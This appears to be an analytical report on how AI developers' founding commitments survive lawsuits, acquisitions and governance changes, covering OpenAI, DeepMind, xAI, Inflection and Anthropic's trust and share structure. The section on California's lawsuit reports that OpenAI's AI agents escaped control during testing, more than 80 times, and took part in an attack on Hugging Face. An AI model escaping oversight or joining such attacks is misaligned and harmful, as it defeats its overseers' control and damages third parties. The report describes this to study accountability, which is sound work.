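Attorneys general in both states are elected and have interests of their own. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Department of Justice listed OpenAI's promise to remain in California among the concessions it had secured. Keeping the company there may help California's economy and tax revenue, but it has no obvious benefit for humanity as a whole. An official who wants a large employer to stay also has a reason not to press it too hard.

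OpenAI and California could also agree to loosen the conditions in their 2025 memorandum. Fried, the legal scholar who studied the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, expects that OpenAI might ask for such changes. In 2031, for example, OpenAI could tell a new attorney general that the safety committee's power to halt releases is causing the country to lose its lead in AI. The attorney general may never have met the people who negotiated the terms, and could accept the argument in good faith. The public would have no vote on the decision and probably no right to challenge it.

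Campaigners can still try to persuade officials to act. The groups behind the *OpenAI Report Card* told Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, in a May 2026 letter that OpenAI's board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". Former employees had earlier filed a brief in Musk's case about the limits OpenAI's nonprofit form placed on it. Neither the letter nor the brief could compel anyone to act, but such efforts can give a busy office evidence and some public support.

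### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta's office sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company in San Francisco Superior Court. In September, it had announced an investigation into the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and it served a subpoena at the end of that month.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, and that hundreds of AI agents then took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report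 on the filing, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said it had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings that California negotiated in 2025 have not given its officials the information they want.

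The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither depends on OpenAI's charitable origin, so the state could bring similar claims against a developer founded for profit. Federal consumer protection law also applies to both kinds of company. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. These laws are better suited to specific statements, such as a claim that a company monitors its tests closely, than to a promise to benefit humanity. A developer that says less about its safety practices gives officials fewer statements to challenge as misleading, though it could still face a nuisance claim.

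California is asking for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a separate violation could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and a court order changing how the company operates. Such an order could affect OpenAI's conduct more directly than any ruling about its founding in Musk's case would have, because a judge could require specific safeguards before the company tests its next dangerous model.

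## What happens to commitments when a developer is bought or merged?

OpenAI has never had a new owner. The same nonprofit has controlled it since 2015, which gave officials and critics a basis for holding it to its commitments. Other developers have changed hands, and a buyer usually owes nothing to the people who heard the original promises. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in 2026. The main questions about each deal are what the developer had promised, who could enforce the promise afterwards, and what happened once keeping it became expensive.

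### DeepMind's conditions of sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google paid $600 million for it in January 2014. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis did not have to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. He could therefore ask for terms. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board, and reportedly also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

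The most detailed account of the board comes from an anonymous source familiar with the sale. This person told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. If this is right, the founders secured a strong promise about the technology they cared about most, but it would have had no effect on ordinary products in the meantime.

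It is much less clear who could have enforced the agreement. People who sell a company can usually sue if the buyer breaks a promise made to them, but DeepMind's founders now worked for Google, and part of their payment depended on staying. DeepMind itself was unlikely to sue because Google owned it outright. Outsiders could not check on either company. The public learned of the ethics board only through a leak, and DeepMind refused for years to tell The Guardian who sat on it or whether it had ever met.

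The founders still had some informal leverage. Many of DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and would have been valuable to a competitor. Successes such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo also gave Google good publicity.

An early test of DeepMind's separateness from Google involved its health division, which ran Streams, an app meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. In 2016 Suleyman wrote that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Google took over the division in November 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract had moved to Google and none would without the hospital's consent, so it may have kept the promise as worded. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* still described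 the commitment as weakening. That seems fair, because the promise was easy to believe only while the division was separate from Google.

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research. According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofits. Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Google had a reasonable case, since DeepMind had lost £282 million in 2017 alone and Google would have been paying for a laboratory it could not direct. But the managers probably would not have negotiated for so long if they had thought the 2014 agreement was enough.

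In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that the aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress. Hassabis ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. The merger made the 2014 conditions hard to apply even in principle, because a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology works only if someone can say which technology is DeepMind's. People from both groups built Gemini, and Google sells it to customers of all kinds.

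### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract and published its own AI principles. In a section called "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. It also withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year. DeepMind and its founders separately signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

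Google's principles were company policy, so Google could change them at any time. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. "Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis told Axios (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025).

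Two months later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 contract's ban on military use. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

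He is partly right, because the 2018 principles already included that test, but they also included flat bans, and Google kept only the test. Alexander Turner, a researcher who resigned over Google's military work, argues that weighing each case is not a principle, because people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later (Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*). This overstates the point a little, since a demanding test can still stop a project. But Turner also points out that Google could have accepted the whole geopolitical argument and still refused particular uses. For example, a company can help an army shoot down missiles without letting it use AI to choose human targets.

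Google's conduct since then has been mixed. In February 2026, a year after deleting the written ban, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but according to records seen by Bloomberg, it withdrew after an internal ethics review.

Two months later, Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports that Turner quotes, the contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful uses, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google also can't weigh the benefits of each use against its harms if the Pentagon doesn't tell it about the use. This objection especially damages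 Hassabis's defence because it relies on his own test.

Employees had much less influence over this deal than over the contract in 2018. In 2024, two hundred DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to give up military contracts, as Nover reported in *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. More than 600 Google employees signed another just before the 2026 deal. Turner drafted 25 pages of proposed limits and oversight rules and sent them to Hassabis, who asked senior policy staff to evaluate them. By Turner's account, the staff never did. That account is one side of a dispute, and parts of it rest on private conversations that nobody else can check.

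The 2018 protest did have one lasting effect. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract before.

Hassabis ran DeepMind throughout this period, so the loss of a founder does not explain what happened. He gave up day-to-day management only in August 2026, when he became the unit's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over and reports to Google's chief executive, told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity "does not change".

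Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signer of the 2018 weapons pledge, left at the same time to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. He said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. Google will be one of its investors.

### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Musk started xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall, and it had to publish a yearly report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. That purpose closely follows the standard definition in benefit corporation laws, so it committed xAI to nothing specific about AI. Musk also gave the company the more distinctive aim of understanding the universe.

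xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, and had not delivered the required reports. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier that year for abandoning its founding purpose. Few people noticed the change at xAI. A year later, Musk's own lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation, and Fortune (2025) listed it as one alongside Anthropic.

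It isn't clear that the promise had become inconvenient when xAI dropped it. Musk may just have found the paperwork pointless. But in the summer of 2024 xAI began running gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, and local groups objected to the pollution. A benefit corporation whose purpose included the environment could not easily have left the turbines out of its yearly report. The public could not have sued over the turbines on the basis of that purpose, though, and Musk controlled the company.

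In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion (The Next Web (2026)). xAI's holding corporation is now a limited liability company inside SpaceX.

xAI's stated aim has lasted better than its legal promise. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes xAI's Grok models as "a core pillar" of a mission to advance humanity's understanding of the universe through "truth-seeking" AI. Judged by wording alone, the aim has survived both mergers. But xAI now belongs to an ordinary Texas company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and no one has a special duty to put that aim first.

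The mergers made little difference to who was in charge. In May 2026, before a planned stock-market listing, Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under the filing, a class of shares with ten votes each will elect a majority of the board after the listing, and Musk can control that election as long as he holds most of the class's votes. Other stockholders therefore can't outvote him, whether he decides to pursue xAI's original aim or drop it.

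Musk's record on openness is not encouraging. He sued OpenAI partly because it had stopped being open, but he testified at the trial that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models (The Mendocino Voice). xAI also cannot count on its early staff to preserve its aims. After a series of departures, Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". An investor group later complained that SpaceX had left this out of its IPO filing (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).

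### Inflection and the hiring deal

Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, left Google in 2022 and started Inflection that year with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. They founded it as a PBC whose stated purpose was to use AI to improve people's well-being and productivity and to spread the benefits widely, including to future generations. Its main product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind and supportive. In 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and was among the first seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

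In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to run a new consumer AI division. It also hired Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, much as it had offered to do with OpenAI's staff four months earlier. Microsoft did not buy the company. Press reports said it paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license the company's models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit.

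Microsoft's deal with Inflection did not change Inflection's legal purpose. Inflection's charter bound the company and its directors, but employees were free to resign, and Microsoft took on none of the charter's duties by hiring them. The directors had to weigh the public benefit before agreeing to the licence, and they could reasonably have argued that a small company would struggle to keep paying for ever-larger models.

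A court might have looked closely at that decision, because Suleyman was about to work for Microsoft and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Delaware's protection for PBC directors covers only those with no personal stake in the outcome. But only stockholders could have sued, and they were getting back more than they had invested.

Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. This may well improve productivity, which was part of Inflection's purpose. But its promise to future generations mattered most while it was trying to build some of the world's most capable models, and the people who could do that had left.

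In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that taking on Inflection's team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to a merger it could review rather than ordinary recruitment. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much. The regulator had no reason to ask what would happen to Inflection's public benefit, because its job was to protect competition.

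Some of Inflection's purpose may have moved to Microsoft with Suleyman. In November 2025 he announced a team there to build "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. This sounds a lot like Inflection's purpose, but at Microsoft it is one executive's programme, and his superiors can change or end it without amending a charter.

### What could a seller do to protect a promise?

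Suppose a much larger company buys all the shares of Alder, the invented developer that promised never to release a model that fails its safety tests. The buyer can replace the directors the next day, and the new board can drop the promise. Alder's founders could make the buyer sign a contract to keep it, and they have the most bargaining power before the sale, when they can still refuse to sell. But if they then go to work for the buyer, they will have to sue their own employer to enforce the contract. They would do better to publish it and give the right to sue to an independent body with its own money. Similarly, when Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Ben & Jerry's secured an independent board that could take its new owner to court.

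A later merger could still defeat a carefully written contract. If the contract covers "Alder's models", the buyer can combine Alder's researchers with its own and release the result under another name. The contract would last longer if it covered every model the buyer trains above a certain level of capability, but a large company will be reluctant to accept limits on its whole AI business to buy a company that would be only a small part of it.

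The promise is hardest to protect from a hiring deal. Alder could license its models on condition that any new version passes the tests. But if the buyer has hired the people who built those models, it may be able to build its own within a year or two and do without the licence. Alder could also give its staff shares that they lose if they leave early, but a rich buyer can pay them for the loss. A mission guardian with a veto over any sale of Alder could do little about a hiring deal, because it could not stop seventy people from resigning.

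## Can Anthropic's structure keep its purpose in force after its founders leave?

Anthropic's charter commits it to the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. To protect that purpose, the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, years before it sold shares to the public. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. In November 2026 the seven co-founders gained a majority of the general stockholder vote, which added a second form of control alongside the Trust's. All seven are still part of this arrangement, so nobody has yet seen how it works without them.

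### How the trust came to elect most of the board

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. Anthropic created the stock at the end of a funding round. It originally let the trust elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic met fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

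Most trusts exist for particular people, such as a family's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead, so someone else has to enforce it. The company can, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, but members of the public cannot.

The board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust's directors include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

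In practice, the trust's appointees did not hold a majority on the board for much of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided whether to release a model if the board had split evenly. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

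Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval comes from someone outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats by themselves.

In its October filing, Anthropic ruled out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees can advise, and they must receive notice before certain major steps, which according to loops include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust would probably have to do this through its directors, who could refuse once the trustees had received notice.

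### Who the trustees are

Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In late October 2026, four of the five positions were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
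- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Anthropic announced that Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, left as the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Cuéllar had also left by October, when Lichtenberg listed the trustees. The trust is supposed to preserve Anthropic's purpose after its founders leave, but so far the trustees have left much faster than the founders.

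Such turnover can bring independence and fresh expertise. But each group of trustees picks the next, so the trustees in 2036 may be several rounds of appointments removed from the founders' own choices. Three trustees who had lost interest in the original purpose could replace the others within a few years by choosing people who agreed with them.

The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before appointing a new trustee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that another party controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The notice gives her a chance to object to a trustee before the appointment, but it doesn't give her a veto.

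The trust's known influence has come mostly from choosing directors. Two of those directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the closing commentary in its *Public Benefit Report*, which the company plans to publish every year. It is much harder to tell whether the trustees have ever changed a decision about a model, because managers may drop a plan before the trust's directors have to oppose it.

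### The listing and the founders' share

Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq in November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks that ran the sale also used their right to buy extra shares, and the offering totalled 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced.

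The company has five classes of stock, set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
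| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The general vote covers most of what stockholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Before the listing, investors with preferred stock elected one of those three. The founders' company can now elect all three with its single Class F share. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

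The founders' extra voting power is recent. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had any before. The founders' influence no longer depends on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep the same voting power. Selling more Class A stock to the public does not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

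Anthropic justifies the share on the grounds that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is a reasonable claim, since they wrote the mission and have kept the company together. But they are judging themselves, and the share protects their control whether they serve the mission or abandon it.

The founders' company has seven members: the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. If a majority of them agree, the company casts its whole 50.1% of the vote as they choose. If not, it splits its votes in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want one candidate for director, three want another, and the seventh won't choose. If 60% of the Class A votes go to the first candidate, so do 60% of the founders' votes. Ordinary stockholders therefore have real power over these elections when the founders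 are deadlocked.

Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the listing. All of it was non-voting Class N, so they can't use those shares to elect a director or outvote the founders. The shares generally convert to Class A if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so new owners could vote them.

Investors and suppliers can still exert pressure in other ways. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Some of its stockholders are also suppliers, with contractual rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Even so, regardless of who elects its board, a company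 with bills this large would find it expensive to hold back a profitable model for six months.

The listing also makes it easier for stockholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose, because about 24,000 shares at the offer price now meet the $2 million minimum.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's trust has always had a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not at first say how large the majority had to be, so critics could not tell whether the failsafe was a last resort or a power that a few big investors might easily use.

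*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes how one critic obtained the charter from Delaware and found voting thresholds in it. Later reports put the threshold at 85% of the voting power. By September 2026, however, the charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

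The listing appears to have moved the power to override the trust from investors to insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This would help explain the new Class E stock, which gives employees a vote on a few matters and nothing else. Popular AI calls these matters "specified protections".

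Mowshowitz's summary does not give a percentage for the override, and the 85% figure dates from before the founders' share existed, so it is safest to treat 85% as the older rule. Even if 85% still applied to the general vote, outside investors could not reach it without the founders, because all the Class A stock together has only 49.9% of the vote. The founders could not reach it alone either. They would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves.

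On both readings, outside investors cannot end the trust against the founders' wishes as long as the founders keep their share. Under the old threshold, founders who wanted to end it would have to persuade stockholders who mostly bought shares to make money. On Mowshowitz's reading, they would have to persuade their own staff, who may care more about the mission but have careers and often a lot of stock at stake.

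### What happens as founders leave

The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. The table follows Mowshowitz's account of the override and assumes the trust keeps its current rights.

| | All seven founders remain | Four have gone | Five have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four directors** | The trust elects them | The trust elects them | The trust elects them |
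| **Three directors** | Any four founders who agree can elect them | Any two founders who agree can elect them | Class A stockholders elect them after the 90 days |
| **Overruling the trust** | Four founders, with the employees | Two founders, with the employees | The founders' share no longer has a part |

While all seven founders remain at the company, neither they nor the trust can easily abandon its purpose if the other resists. Suppose the founders want to release a model that has failed an important safety test. If the trust has filled all its seats, the four directors it appointed can outvote the other three. The founders then have to give way, win over a director, or persuade employees to join them in overruling the trust. An override would take time and probably become public, so it would be a drastic way to settle a dispute over one model.

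Anthropic's structure protects a commitment less well if the founders, the trust's directors and the employees all come to think it no longer makes sense. Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, while every founder was still at the company.

The founders' power is most concentrated just before it expires. After four founders have left, the remaining three still control 50.1% of the general vote, and two of them can decide how to use it. Those two might own almost no stock by then and might disagree with everything their former colleagues wanted.

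If only three founders remain and one leaves, the other two lose their control over three board seats after 90 days. A founder who objected to a decision could therefore threaten to leave, and the other two would have to take the threat seriously. This might protect the mission, or it might just give one person considerable bargaining power over unrelated matters.

When a fifth founder leaves and the 90 days pass, ordinary stockholders can elect three directors. The board then splits into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, so stockholders can replace only part of the board each year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. It would also slow a takeover of Anthropic, but the trust's four seats are the stronger barrier, since a buyer could acquire every Class A share and still elect only three of seven directors.

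Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at this stage. It would certainly choose most of the people who oversee the company, though it would still have no authority over daily management. The trust's security would depend on what happens to the override. If the founders' role in it ends and nobody inherits it, the trust could become almost impossible to remove. If their role passes to the Class A stockholders, the trust would face the investor pressure that the founders' share now protects it from. Even then, an 85% rule would make the trust hard for investors to remove, because they could not reach that threshold if the holders of a fifth of the votes did not take part.

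Anthropic has also prepared for the loss of the trust's own stock. If Class T stock ended up with someone who was not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". These charter provisions are a weak backstop, since the legal duty to balance profit with public benefit leaves directors a lot of discretion, and the new stockholder could choose most of the directors.

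The founders' share could end fairly soon. OpenAI lost eight of its eleven founders (about 73%) in less than nine years. If Anthropic's founders had left at that pace, five of the seven (71%) would be gone by around 2030, and the founders' share would end. They have stayed much longer than OpenAI's did, so a later date is more likely, but people who want Anthropic's commitments to last for decades cannot rely on the founders' votes.

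### Does the threat of removal make trustees sensible or weak?

Fried and Reiter, the legal scholars who studied OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, see it as a strength that Anthropic's trustees can be removed. Fortune (2026) reports the argument that Anthropic is the better model because a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust, even though Anthropic has not solved the conflict between mission and money. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Anthropic's trustees can legally lose their power, so they have a reason to explain themselves, listen to objections and avoid steps that almost everyone else would find reckless. Investors may also be more willing to fund a company if its trustees can't ruin it on a whim. The supermajority requirement means an ordinary disagreement would not be enough to remove the trustees.

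Critics of the trust conclude the opposite from the same fact. The trust is most useful when it stops something that the people with money and power want very much, and that is when they would use the failsafe. The trustees might therefore give way before anyone threatened them. Critics also object to the secrecy around the trust. The post on Anthropic's charter treats the absence of anything alarming in the charter as only "a small positive update". Loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit how the trust chooses directors.

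Fried and Reiter's argument fits the arrangement before the listing better than the present one. They described removal by investors, but the founders and employees now appear to hold that power. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei because they believed he had misled them about a safety test. Anthropic's employees could join the founders in overruling the trust. They would not have to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did to bring Altman back in November 2023.

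This would be less destructive than a mass walkout, and it might correct a foolish decision by the trustees. But it would also make the trust weakest in a dispute with a popular chief executive, when independent oversight may be needed most. The trustees would have to convince a large part of the staff, probably within days and with evidence they could share, and OpenAI's directors failed to convince theirs.

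The critics' case seems stronger when there is a direct conflict with the founders, but most threats to a founding commitment are smaller. A trust director who asks for four more weeks of testing or opposes a contract is unlikely to provoke a vote of the entire staff. The directors can probably use their majority in such cases without much fear of removal, as long as the trustees keep the seats filled.

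### A governance body or a safety body?

Even a secure trust would protect Anthropic's purpose only if its trustees recognised when the company was straying from that purpose. Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He means that its members seem able to appoint sensible directors and keep a company honest, but are less clearly able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

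Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its four current members built their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics, and none of them in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The directors on Anthropic's safety and risk committee come from business and government.

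There is a decent case for choosing people like Bernanke and Narasimhan. Trustees elect directors rather than inspect models, and a technical expert may be bad at standing up to a chief executive. In Anthropic's announcement that he was joining, Bernanke said AI's effects would partly depend on "the institutions we build around it". He has studied how banks worsen financial crises and led the Federal Reserve during one. Narasimhan leads a company that must prove to regulators that its products are safe before selling them, which is more relevant here than most boardroom experience.

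A general overseer must rely on specialists to point out problems, and at Anthropic most of those specialists work for the company. If managers replaced a slow test for deceptive behaviour with a quicker one and told the board that the two were equivalent, a good governance body would ask whether anyone disagreed. A trustee who had worked on such tests might know that the quicker one misses the most worrying cases, even if no employee came forward to say so. The trust will need such a trustee more as founders with technical backgrounds leave. The trustees can appoint one at any time, and they still had an empty seat when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

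## Why do commitments change even when the founders stay?

All seven of Anthropic's founders still worked there in February 2026, when the company withdrew its best-known safety promise. Mark Zuckerberg had run Meta for more than twenty years when it stopped giving away its strongest AI model. Neither company had changed owners or legal form. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to influence a developer by persuading its founders, because the founders made these changes.

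Both promises came after the company's first days, so they are founding commitments only in a loose sense. But each was an early public statement of how the company would handle powerful models.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of if-then rules for managing catastrophic risks. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

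Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined. It first applied the third level's safeguards in May 2025. That month it also amended a footnote so that the level's security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Firstpost quotes the company as saying it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but Anthropic (2026) describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. TIME reported that Anthropic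 would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its commitments. It had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and slower studies finish only after more powerful models are out. It had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they mostly hadn't. The policy's highest levels might also require safeguards that no company can build alone. The research organisation RAND had judged one such security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the levels it had left blank so that compliance was easy, but it decided this would undermine the policy's spirit.

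Anthropic said it was making the change before its models reached the higher levels. This was only just true, because two weeks earlier Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy page that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and that its policy had always neglected the ordinary harms of current AI.

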